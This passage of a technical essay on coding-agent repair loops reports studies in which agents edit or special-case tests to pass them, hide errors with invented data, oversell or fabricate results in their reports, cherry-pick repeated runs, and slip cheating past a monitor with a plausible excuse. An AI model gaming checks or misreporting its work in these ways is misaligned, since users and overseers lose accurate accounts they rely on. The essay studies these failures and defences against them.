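| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after | 30.3 | 40.1 |

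Before training, repair worked about as well as generating new samples. The untrained models often returned the same program despite the error report. After training, repair was clearly better, and the models made larger changes between attempts.

The trained models also used the information in the output. When Gehring and colleagues replaced it with output from an unrelated problem, far fewer repairs succeeded. But training didn't remove the limit on useful repairs. With the total number of programs held fixed, the trained models did best with up to five attempts per conversation, and allowing ten didn't help further.

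Reasoning models and agents are now commonly trained with rewards of this kind, so the decline that Adnan and Kuhn measured on small HumanEval problems may be weaker in current models. Those problems are too easy to show whether the decline is weaker.

### Restarting on whole repositories

An agent that starts over on a HumanEval problem discards only one short function, but on a large project it also discards the work it did to find the relevant code.

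Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, studied this with 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of open model and harness. They simulated stopping a run after 20,000 tokens and replacing it with another recorded run on the same task, with both runs under one cap. They varied the cap, the share of runs stopped and the way of choosing them, giving 224 settings. In 216 of them, letting the first run continue solved more tasks for no more tokens, or as many tasks for fewer. Seven of the other eight were exact ties.

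With a cap of 75,000 tokens, SWE-agent running on Qwen3.5 solved 28.7% of tasks when its runs continued without a restart. When the harness restarted the half of the runs that looked least promising, it solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens. The replacement runs had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the project again.

The harness also had no good way to choose which runs to stop. The researchers trained several programs to predict failure from the first 20,000 tokens of a run. Given one successful and one failed run on the same task, the programs picked the successful one about half the time, no better than chance. In the largest dataset, the agent had run a test within the first 20,000 tokens in 87.5% of runs. Repeated runs on the same task tended to end the same way, so when a run would have failed, its replacement often failed too.

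These results don't contradict the HumanEval experiments, in which the model started over after a failed test had shown that its finished program was wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues interrupted runs that might still have succeeded. They also counted the length of the record rather than the provider's bill, which could make fresh starts look relatively expensive, since a new run begins with a short context.

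An agent can also start over without losing all its work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to detect and stop attempts that were likely to fail. They tested two ways of restarting on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, averaging over five runs. Without restarts, an agent using Qwen3.6-27B resolved 66.6% of the tasks. When it restarted from scratch, it resolved 66.8%. When it restarted without the old conversation but could inspect the old code changes and choose whether to apply them, it resolved 71.8%.

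Reusing the old changes helped most when the monitor had stopped a run by mistake. The setting used here allowed it to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Of these stopped runs, 27.5% failed when restarted from nothing, compared with 8.8% when the new run could reuse the changes. Reusing the changes also increased token use by 43.8%, compared with 18.2% for starting from nothing, so some of its advantage may come from the extra tokens.

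The agent in the new run had been warned that the old changes were unverified. Without that warning, an agent can easily go wrong. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), five leading agents received projects or machines containing another agent's failed work, with no sign that it had failed. On tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE, their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started with clean files. In most of their failed runs, the agents handed in code that failed the same tests as the earlier agent's work. A harness that clears the conversation to start over should therefore also restore the original files, or at least tell the agent that the existing changes may be wrong.

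### Choosing between a repair and a fresh start

Whether to try another repair or start over depends on each option's chance of success and its cost. Suppose the next repair would solve 15% of the remaining failures, a fresh start would solve 20%, and each costs $1. Starting over is better, because $100 would solve 20 tasks on average, compared with 15 for repairs.

If a fresh start instead costs $2, because the agent has to explore the project again, the same $100 pays for only 50 fresh starts. These fix 10 tasks, so repair is better. With these success rates, a fresh start is worth choosing only if it costs less than about 1.33 times as much as a repair (20 / 15).

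The choice between repairing and starting over depends on all the repairs the remaining budget allows, not only the next one. If an agent has exactly $2 left for a task, it can make two repairs or one fresh start. The first repair succeeds 15% of the time and a fresh start 20%, so the two repairs match the fresh start if the second fixes about 6% of the failures left by the first. In Arimbur's experiment, the success rates of the second and third repairs were well above that threshold, and the fourth's was below it.

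A development team can estimate these rates from its own records of similar tasks, but they are averages and may be far off for a particular bug. They also cover only failures that the agent or harness has noticed. If wrong code passes the agent's self-tests, nothing prompts a repair or a fresh start.

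## How a loop settles on a wrong result

An agent usually keeps repairing its code until it sees no more errors. Wrong code can reach that point too, and it does so in four main ways:

- The agent misunderstands the task and writes self-tests that contain the same misunderstanding.
- The agent hides an error by catching it and carrying on, filling in a default value or making up data.
- The agent edits a failing test, or writes code that works only for the cases in the test.
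- The agent reports a success that the record of the run doesn't support.

Data-analysis agents often fail without warning. *Fail Loudly* (2026) covers 580 zero-scoring runs by an agent called DS-STAR on three data-analysis benchmarks. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure.

### How far to trust a passed test

Passing self-tests is weaker evidence that an agent's code is correct when the agent rarely writes correct code. Suppose that correct code always passes the agent's self-tests and that wrong code passes 20% of the time. If 50 of 100 attempts are correct, all 50 pass, and so do 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so 50 of the 60 passing programs (83%) are correct. If only 10 of the 100 attempts are correct, those 10 pass along with 18 of the 90 wrong ones, so only 10 of the 28 passing programs (36%) are correct, although the tests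 are just as good.

In general, if a share p of attempts is correct and a share f of wrong attempts passes, then:

share of passing programs that are correct = p / (p + f(1 − p))

Repeated attempts lower p, because mostly hard tasks are left. Suppose an agent has 1,000 tasks and tries each one until a program passes, up to three times. On half the tasks, each attempt has an 80% chance of being correct. The other half are too hard for the agent, so every attempt is wrong. Wrong code still passes 20% of the time. On average, this happens:

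| Attempt | Tasks still open | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 400 | 120 | 77% |
| Second | 480 | 64 | 83 | 43% |
| Third | 333 | 10 | 65 | 14% |

The second and third attempts together add 74 correct programs and 148 wrong ones. A pass after several failures therefore deserves less trust than a pass on the first attempt.

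In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had each model write 200 programs for every HumanEval problem and went through them in random order until one passed the benchmark's own tests. They then ran that program on a much larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. The more attempts they allowed, the more often the program that passed the benchmark's tests was wrong. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models.

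The researchers also calculated when to stop trying. They counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if attempts cost nothing. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. In the example above, a second attempt adds more wrong programs than correct ones, so a penalty of 1 is enough to rule it out.

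These models are old, and their attempts were independent of each other. In a repair loop, the agent also sees which test failed, which can help it find the mistake but can also lead it to write code that satisfies only that test.

### Self-tests that repeat a misreading

Self-tests can let through far more than 20% of wrong code. In the experiment on banning execution, the commercial agents failed some tasks they had tested. In 81% to 100% of those failures, at least one of the agents' own checks had passed.

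*Coding Triangle* (2025) compares two kinds of test. In the first, a model wrote both the inputs and the expected answers, and its programs scored up to 40% higher on these tests than on the real ones. In the second, the model generated random inputs and a correct program supplied the answers, and the difference was at most 5%. The expected answers therefore seem to cause more trouble than the choice of inputs, as with North's 120 in the sales example. The model's own tests were still worth running because they caught some of its mistakes.

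The order in which the agent writes code and tests also matters. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared tests that models wrote after faulty code with tests they wrote independently of it. Tests written after the code had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than that of the independent tests. The models had copied the code's mistakes into the tests, so the tests matched the faulty code.

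Rerunning the whole task may not expose a misreading either. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), the wrong fixes that an agent produced in five runs on the same task were far more alike than fixes for unrelated tasks. Some of that similarity is inevitable, because fixes for one bug tend to change the same lines, but we would also expect it if the agent misread the task in the same way each time.

Different models also tended to fail silently on the same tasks. GPT-5 and Llama 4 both failed silently on about half of the tasks where at least one of them did. But on 16 tasks, only one of the four models in the study failed silently, so checking the result with a different model might expose some of these mistakes.

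Giving the model a written specification to test against helps only a little. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models given explicit specifications and inputs that triggered the faults still wrote tests that detected at most about 30% of the faults. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) points out that a person still has to make sure the specification is correct.

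### Tests written by somebody else

Tests from a project's own developers aren't based on the agent's misreading, but they can be too weak. *UTBoost* (2025) describes a system that generates extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. The system identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about 5% of the set, whose original tests could let a wrong fix pass and count as resolved. OpenAI's later audit of the same benchmark found tests that reject working fixes, so a resolve rate can be too high or too low.

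People who read the code find problems that the tests miss. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tests written by open-source developers on 38% of tasks. Reviewers checked some of the agent's changes by hand, and none was ready for the project to accept as it stood. Readiness is a stricter standard than correctness, and METR notes that the agent often got the core of the job right. The sample was also small, and the 38% has a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

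Security flaws are especially easy to miss because most tests check what a program does for ordinary users, not what an attacker could make it do. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 1,030 records of runs from seven agent frameworks on security-related tasks. In 170 of them, the researchers confirmed a silent failure, in which the code passed its tests but was insecure.

### Errors that the code hides

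An agent can also get rid of an error message without dealing with its cause. When the sales script crashed on the missing "region" column, the agent could have changed line 6 to this instead of looking for the real heading:

```
amounts[row.get("region", "Unknown")].append(float(row["amount"]))
```

The new line uses "Unknown" whenever the column is missing, so the script now finishes with exit code 0 and prints a single average of 112 for a region called "Unknown". It no longer produces the traceback that would have led the agent to the misspelled heading. Agents removed compiler errors in much the same way during the port of Bun, by replacing faulty functions with empty ones.

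*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes runs in which Llama 4 Maverick analysed customer data using a guessed column name, "age", instead of the real one, "AGE_YRS". The code checked for missing columns or caught the resulting errors, so instead of crashing, the script reported an average age of 0.0 or a total of zero customers. The model then read this output, identified the zero average as an error, looked at the headings and corrected the script. Overall, it succeeded in 22 of 30 runs.

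The model detected the mistake because the default value was absurd. If the script had skipped only the rows it couldn't read, the average might have looked normal. Reading the output doesn't always help. In another run, a model that couldn't fix its Python errors identified that it had no real data, but still gave hypothetical data as its final answer.

Such failures can last a long time in a system that runs unattended. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, protected by 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. Failures still went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In the most dangerous kind, the model turned an error into a fluent, plausible message for the user. The longest-lasting failures came from the connections between parts of the system, where no test ran.

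### Permission to report failure

Agents may invent answers partly because nobody has told them they can decline to give one. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests this with tools that return wrong data but no error. The harness checks each result against properties that must always hold, such as that a year can't have fewer orders than one of its months.

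Agents warned that a result had failed the check still reported the suspect figure in 64.4% of runs. When a short prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the share of wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. The effect varied a lot between models, with some giving no wrong answers and one still wrong 59% of the time. The same prompt made no difference without evidence that something had gone wrong, so agents seem to need both that evidence and permission to say they can't determine the answer.

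The harness can supply that sign while an analysis is running. In *Fail Loudly*, a system called RADAR checks the agent's work at each stage, so a bad step leads to a revision instead of a normal-looking table. RADAR raised scores on all three benchmarks and reduced the number of silent errors.

### Changing the tests or fitting the code to them

Some agents make a failing test pass without fixing the code. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend.

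In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating with tests that no correct program could pass. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained programming problems, and made two versions of each. In one version, they changed a single expected answer so that it contradicted the task description. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had cheated.

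On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test expected a wrong answer and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. In the second case, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and OpenAI's o3 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the shorter problems, where GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time when one test expected a wrong answer.

The simplest method was to edit the test, which accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Some solutions made an exception for the case in the test. If a test wrongly treats 7 as not prime, a program can return the wrong answer only for 7. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, to pass two tests that required different error codes.

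When the agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their cheating rate on the contradictory version of the tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Their average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%. The researchers suggest that models are more inclined to cheat after honest attempts have failed, which is another reason to be suspicious of a pass that comes only after several attempts.

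Some real tests are wrong, and these rates show what can happen when they are. But real tests seldom contradict the task so directly, so the rates don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work.

### What reduces cheating

The researchers tried several remedies. The table gives cheating rates, in percent, on tasks with contradictory tests:

| Remedy | Model and benchmark | Without it | With it |
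|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92 | 1 |
| Strict instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66 | 54 |
| Strict instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55 | 50 |
| A way to stop and call for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54 | 9 |
| A way to stop and call for a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49 | 12 |

The strict instructions told the agent to stop and point out any faulty test. In the last two rows, the agent could also submit a set phrase that ended the run and flagged the task for a person. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, and it slightly lowered performance on ordinary tasks.

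Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss. It worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests, but it couldn't stop an agent from writing special cases into its own code.

Telling a model not to cheat may achieve very little. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers ran o3 on a programming task 20 times with each of several prompts. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use methods the task's designer would have intended (results reprinted in Rogero, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). With 20 runs per prompt, a difference of ten points is only two runs.

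Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR's prompts mostly just forbade cheating, whereas the strict instructions in ImpossibleBench also told the model what to do instead. That may be why the ImpossibleBench instructions worked better, although the tasks also differed.

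How much of the scoring program the agent can see may also matter. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in which the model could read the whole scoring program. Visibility might not be the only cause, because RE-Bench tasks may be harder and METR ran them with a different harness.

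Another remedy is to have a second model, called a monitor, read the record of the run. In ImpossibleBench, Claude monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks. On SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In some of the cases they missed, the agent had given a plausible excuse. One agent was supposed to stop a program from using outdated setting names, but a faulty test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent wrote code that passed the test and described it as "backward compatibility", and the monitor did not flag it.

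### Visible tests on larger projects

An agent can pass the tests it sees without cheating and still produce a program that doesn't work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programs to write from scratch, ranging from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each separate feature. Hidden tests combined those features as a real user would, without adding requirements.

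Almost every agent scored close to 100% on the visible tests. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Large gaps between the two scores were more common on large programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

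Most of the gap came from features that worked alone but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping records couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but they acknowledge that this agent, which had built what the visible tests checked for, wasn't deliberately cheating.

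Deliberate cheating was rare, but one case shows how a loop can discard better work. Codex had to write a compiler for the programming language C. At one stage it had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent kept the table because it had the higher visible score.

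Letting the agents run longer didn't reliably close the gap. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. More tests seem to help when the agent can do the work and lacks only the feedback.

Stronger models had smaller gaps in this experiment, but in ImpossibleBench more capable models generally cheated more. Rogero finds the evidence mixed and lists several cases from 2026. In one, the software company Cursor examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had looked up a known fix instead of working one out. Hidden tests can't detect this, because the fix is correct.

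### Reports that the record doesn't support

Users often see only the agent's closing message. *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, examines how often that message is misleading, using 8,600 real coding sessions. Transluce says an agent is overselling when a user who read only its messages would think the work was more complete or better tested than it was, and the agent had the information to give an accurate account.

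Claude Opus 5 judged each session, and GPT-5.6 Sol then challenged every severe verdict to weed out mistakes. Severe overselling, meaning cases that were blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, occurred in 1.8% of sessions. This figure excludes honest mistakes. It isn't comparable with the 69.8% of failed data analyses that ended silently, because most coding sessions don't fail and a wrong result can be an honest mistake. The true rate may be higher, because Transluce found it difficult to detect agents that misled users by omission.

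In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about the design of a program. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a decision for each one, saved the decisions in a file for other agents to follow, and showed the user a summary. The user asked where the answers had come from. In a much milder case, an agent listed a new link on a web page as "verified working", although it had no way to log in and see the page.

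In data analysis, an agent's explanation of a result may not match its calculation. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that says it excluded trial accounts when its database query included them. The answer looks normal, so a user can find the problem only by reading the query.

Written reports can also mislead by describing only the best results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way of training language models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared their methods with one recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

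Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance between runs, so the best of several can look like progress. If a useless method has a 50% chance of beating the old one in a single run, the best of five runs beats it 97% of the time. According to the records, both agents recognised that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning higher-scoring saved versions of the model.

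Fable 5's report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both reports barely acknowledged the earlier work their methods relied on. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes part of the benefit of handing it over.

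## How a loop stalls or never ends

Some runs keep using tokens without making progress. The model may stall, spending a stretch of turns without bringing the task closer to completion, or the program around it may have a flaw that leaves nothing certain to end the loop. If the model stalls and no cap applies, the run continues until somebody notices. A working cap limits the money a stall wastes, and a missing cap does no harm while the model keeps finishing its tasks.

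### What a stall looks like

The agent in the sales example could stall in at least four ways:

- It runs the script again without changing anything and gets the same KeyError.
- It changes "region" to "Region", then to "REGION", then back to "Region", and gets an error each time. Huang and colleagues observed models cycling between wrong versions like this.
- It prints the top line of sales.csv again, although the heading is already in its context.
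- It writes about what it might do next but doesn't issue a command or edit a file.

The best-known figures on repetition come from MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems, where several agents share a task. Cemri and Pan (2025) based it on more than 1,600 recorded runs from seven systems. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists step repetition as the most common failure, at 15.7%, and failure to recognise when to stop at 12.4%.

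These are shares of all the failures recorded, and one run can contain several, so they don't show how often a run stalls. They also come from teams of agents, so they are only a rough guide to what a single coding agent does. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the teams in MAST shared a workspace and a central coordinator, and that step repetition doesn't arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context.

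Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, counted "no-action" turns, in which the agent neither changed a file nor issued a new command. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The harness OpenCode averaged 2.0 to 2.16 of these turns per task, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for Goose. The gap appeared with both models, so the harness seems to be the main cause.

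OpenCode's runs lasted 22 to 27 turns on average, so fewer than one turn in ten was idle, and some of those may have been useful thinking. Fifteen of its 100 runs failed by reaching a limit, compared with 19 for Goose and 23 for OpenHands. OpenCode's figure may have been lower because it had only a time limit in this experiment and no limit on turns.

Alternation is harder to measure in code, but an early experiment outside programming shows how common it can be. *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Model has not Succeeded* (2024) describes models steering several agents across a grid. The models never made an illegal jump, but in 77% of the failures the agents moved back and forth within one area of the map. Most of the other failures were very long detours. A run can therefore stall even when every step is allowed and produces no error.

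### Why models repeat themselves

A loop that keeps repeating itself has several likely causes, and it is hard to tell which one applies to a given run. One is that a model tends to continue the pattern in its context, which is how Sinha and colleagues explained why errors spread. If its earlier turns contain the same command three times, the model may issue it a fourth time.

The model's settings can make this worse. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so a context that has barely changed tends to produce the same command again. The forum post *Gemini 2.5-flash stuck in a tool call loop* describes rare cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the temperature at zero, endlessly called one tool with the same inputs. This happened when the developer gave the model tools and also required an answer in a fixed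 format. Switching off the model's reasoning seemed to make the loops less frequent, but this is one developer's impression.

The harness can also cause repetition by removing information the agent still needs. According to Bui, when an agent reads a file in OpenDev, the context keeps only a note that it read the file and how long the file was. If the agent needs the contents later, it has to read the file again. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people use through chat apps, has a guard for a related problem. According to its *Tool-loop detection*, the guard switches on after the harness has shortened the context and retried, and ends the run if the agent then keeps making the same call and getting the same result.

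### Loops without an effective limit

A stalled model should eventually reach a cap, but *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies programs in which it might not. The paper defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a path through the program keeps triggering costly actions, or keeps adding to stored text, with no effective limit to stop it. The costly actions include model calls, tool calls and runs of other agents. The code allows such a loop to run forever, but in practice it usually ends because the model finishes.

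One of their examples comes from Bisheng, an open-source platform for building AI applications. In simplified form, the code works like this:

```
finish = None
while finish is None or finish == "tool_calls":
    reply = call_model(messages)
    finish = reply.finish_reason
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages = messages + [reply, call.arguments]
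        else:
            break              # leaves the "for" loop only
return reply
```

Each reply has a label giving the reason the model stopped writing. If the label is "tool_calls", the reply contains a tool call, and the outer loop repeats. If the call is for a web search, the program adds it to the messages and sends the longer list back to the model, so each round tends to cost more than the last. If the call is for any other tool, the `break` ends only the inner loop, and the program sends the model the same messages again.

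The loop ends when the model's output no longer contains a tool call. The code has no maximum number of rounds and no time limit, so the program would keep running as long as the model kept calling the search tool.

Two other cases are closer to a repair loop. A program called LiteRAG requests a plan from a model and tries to read it. If the plan is badly formatted, it ignores the error and requests another, with no limit on the number of requests. When an assistant published by NVIDIA gets an empty reply, it adds a message to the conversation asking for a real answer and calls the model again, also with no limit. Either method would work well with a limit of, say, three retries.

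### How the researchers found these loops

Hou and colleagues built a program called IAL-Scan, which examines source code without running it. It works in four stages:

1. It translates each project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, stored text and limits. This is necessary because developers build agents with different frameworks (software kits), and a framework can create a loop that isn't visible as one in the project's own code.
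2. It draws a graph of which step can lead to which, and finds every set of steps from which the program can return to where it started.
3. It keeps the cycles that can repeat something costly or keep adding to stored text, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.
4. A language model, GPT-5.5, discards candidates that look harmless, and people check the rest.

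The researchers applied it to 6,549 Python projects from GitHub that use one of eight agent frameworks. The first three stages produced 340 candidates, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74. The researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The other six did have a limit, but in a place where IAL-Scan couldn't trace it. The confirmed failures were of these kinds:

| What repeats without an effective limit | Failures |
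|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected answer | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 |
| Workflows that return to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that lead back into the agent | 7 |
| Delegation to other agents, or feedback from an evaluator | 5 |

Sixty-five of the 68 could run up charges for model calls, and 19 could fill the model's context.

GPT-5.5's part of the process varied between runs. When the researchers repeated the scan twice, the first three stages gave the same 340 candidates, but only 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed failures survived the fourth. They also asked Codex, running on the same model, to look for unbounded loops in the 264 projects that had candidates. It found 50 of the 68 and used about 34 times as many tokens as IAL-Scan. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 are all failures it had found. The researchers also found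 seven failures in the other methods' results that IAL-Scan had missed.

### How a limit can miss the path that repeats

Loop limits are standard in the field to which all eight frameworks belong. LangChain, for example, lets developers set a maximum number of iterations and warns that switching it off may cause an infinite loop. But a developer can leave a limit out, disable it, set it too high to matter or put it in the wrong place.

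Suppose a program runs an agent with a maximum of 20 turns, then asks a second model to review the result:

```
approved = False
while not approved:
    result = run_agent(task, max_turns=20)
    approved = reviewer(result)
```

If the reviewer rejects the result, the program runs the agent again and restarts its turn count from zero. With a limit of 20 turns per run, the agent may have taken 1,000 turns after 50 rejections without exceeding the limit. A developer who searched the code for a limit would find this one, but it doesn't cap the number of reruns.

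A time limit on individual commands has the same weakness. It stops a command that hangs, but an agent can still run any number of short ones.

The limit works if it counts something that happens in every repetition. In the example, the program could allow three reviews, or set one limit on total turns across all the agent's runs. The coding agent Aider limits its repair loop this way. After the model edits the code, Aider runs the tests and an automatic check for coding errors, and sends any failures back to the model. According to *Inside the Scaffold*, this can happen up to a fixed number of times before control returns to the user.

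Hou and colleagues want frameworks to do more to limit loops by default. A framework can identify which steps can lead back to the model, so it could apply one budget to the whole path and warn the developer about any cycle that has no limit. They advise developers not to rely on the model to stop calling tools or to eventually produce a valid plan.

### Why the count is not a failure rate

IAL-Scan found code that could repeat without a limit in 47 of 6,549 projects, or about 0.7%. The researchers didn't measure how often that code actually does so, and a project with such a loop might finish normally thousands of times before a model's replies keep it going.

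The count also gives each project equal weight, whether it has one user or a million. A project needed only one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, to be included.

The share of projects with this flaw is probably higher than 0.7%. IAL-Scan covers only Python and eight frameworks, and it missed at least seven failures among the projects the researchers examined more closely. They didn't apply the same extra checks to the more than 6,000 projects where the scan found no candidates.

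Hou and colleagues excluded stalls, in which the model makes no progress, from their scan because nobody can find them by reading the source code. An agent with a 200-turn limit can waste every turn in a program that the scan would not flag.

### How a harness can detect a stall

A cap ends a stalled run only after the agent has used up the whole allowance. Some harnesses try to end it earlier by looking for repetition. A thorough detector would go through five steps after each command:

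1. Make a fingerprint of the command and its arguments, which are the details that go with it, such as a file name. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, and identical text always gives the same one.
2. Count how often that fingerprint appears among the agent's recent commands.
3. Check whether two fingerprints have been alternating.
4. Check whether anything has changed since the last time the agent ran this command, such as the project's files or the list of failing tests.
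5. If the commands are repeating and nothing has changed, warn the agent, restart it or stop the run.

As pseudocode, with illustrative thresholds:

```
f = fingerprint(command, arguments)
recent = the last 20 fingerprints, including f
repeating = f appears at least 3 times in recent
alternating = the last 6 fingerprints are A B A B A B
no_change = files and failing tests are the same
            as after the previous f
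if (repeating or alternating) and no_change:
    respond()
```

The fourth step matters a great deal in a repair loop because an agent that repeatedly edits a file and runs the tests will issue the same test command each time. If six tests fail after the first edit, four after the second and one after the third, the agent is making good progress, but a detector that checks only the commands would count three repeats.

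Detecting a loop also depends on what counts as one repeat. A model can issue several commands in one turn before it receives any results. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, describes an optional detector in *Doom loop detection*. The detector counts five identical calls in one turn as a single attempt, because the model had no result yet to show that the first call didn't help.

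### Three detectors compared

The open-source agents OpenDev, OpenHands and Gemini CLI each use some of these steps. OpenDev fingerprints each call by its tool and arguments and keeps the 20 most recent calls. If the same fingerprint appears three times, the harness skips the call and adds a warning to the context. If the agent then repeats the call, the harness pauses and asks the user whether to allow it.

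OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* describes a system that also checks the results of actions. It looks for five patterns: the same action with the same result, the same action followed by errors, several messages in a row with no progress, two actions that keep alternating, and repeated errors caused by a full context. The detector is on by default and checks only events since the user's last message.

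Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, detects loops in two ways. A simple check catches identical tool calls, and later in a long run a language model reads the recent turns and judges whether the agent is stuck. *Module loop_guard*, the documentation for a detector modelled on Gemini CLI's, describes how the harness responds to identical calls. It first tells the agent to reconsider, and stops the run only if it detects a loop again. Gemini CLI has loop detection on by default, and the number of turns is unlimited unless the user sets a maximum.

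| | OpenDev | OpenHands | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Tool and arguments | Action and result | Tool and arguments, then a model's judgement |
| When it responds | 3 identical calls in the last 20 | 4 identical results, 3 errors, 3 messages or 6 alternating cycles | Identical calls in a row, with model checks starting at turn 40 |
| Response | Warning, then a pause for the user | Can halt the run | Feedback to the agent, then a stop |

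As Bui describes OpenDev's rule, running the same test command three times within 20 calls would set off the warning, even if the agent had fixed a bug before each rerun. OpenHands avoids this when the test output changes, because it also requires the results to match.

OpenHands could miss some repeats for a different reason. According to its documentation, it compares the agent's thought as well as the tool and the action. If the agent runs the same failing command four times but explains it differently each time, the actions may not count as identical.

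Claude Code and Codex have no detectors like these, according to *Module loop_guard*. OpenClaw has one, but its main part is off by default, and so is OpenRouter's. A harness without a detector relies on the model to detect that it is stuck and on any caps the user has set.

### False alarms

Sometimes repeating a command is the right thing to do. Suppose an agent starts a build, the process that turns source code into a finished program, and the build takes eight minutes. The agent checks it once a minute:

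```
minute 1    build_status    still building
minute 2    build_status    still building
minute 3    build_status    still building
minute 4    build_status    still building
...
minute 8    build_status    finished
```

The first seven checks are identical. OpenDev's detector would respond to the third and OpenHands' to the fourth, halfway through a build that was going well. Checking for changes in files or test results might not help, because the agent may see no change until the build finishes.

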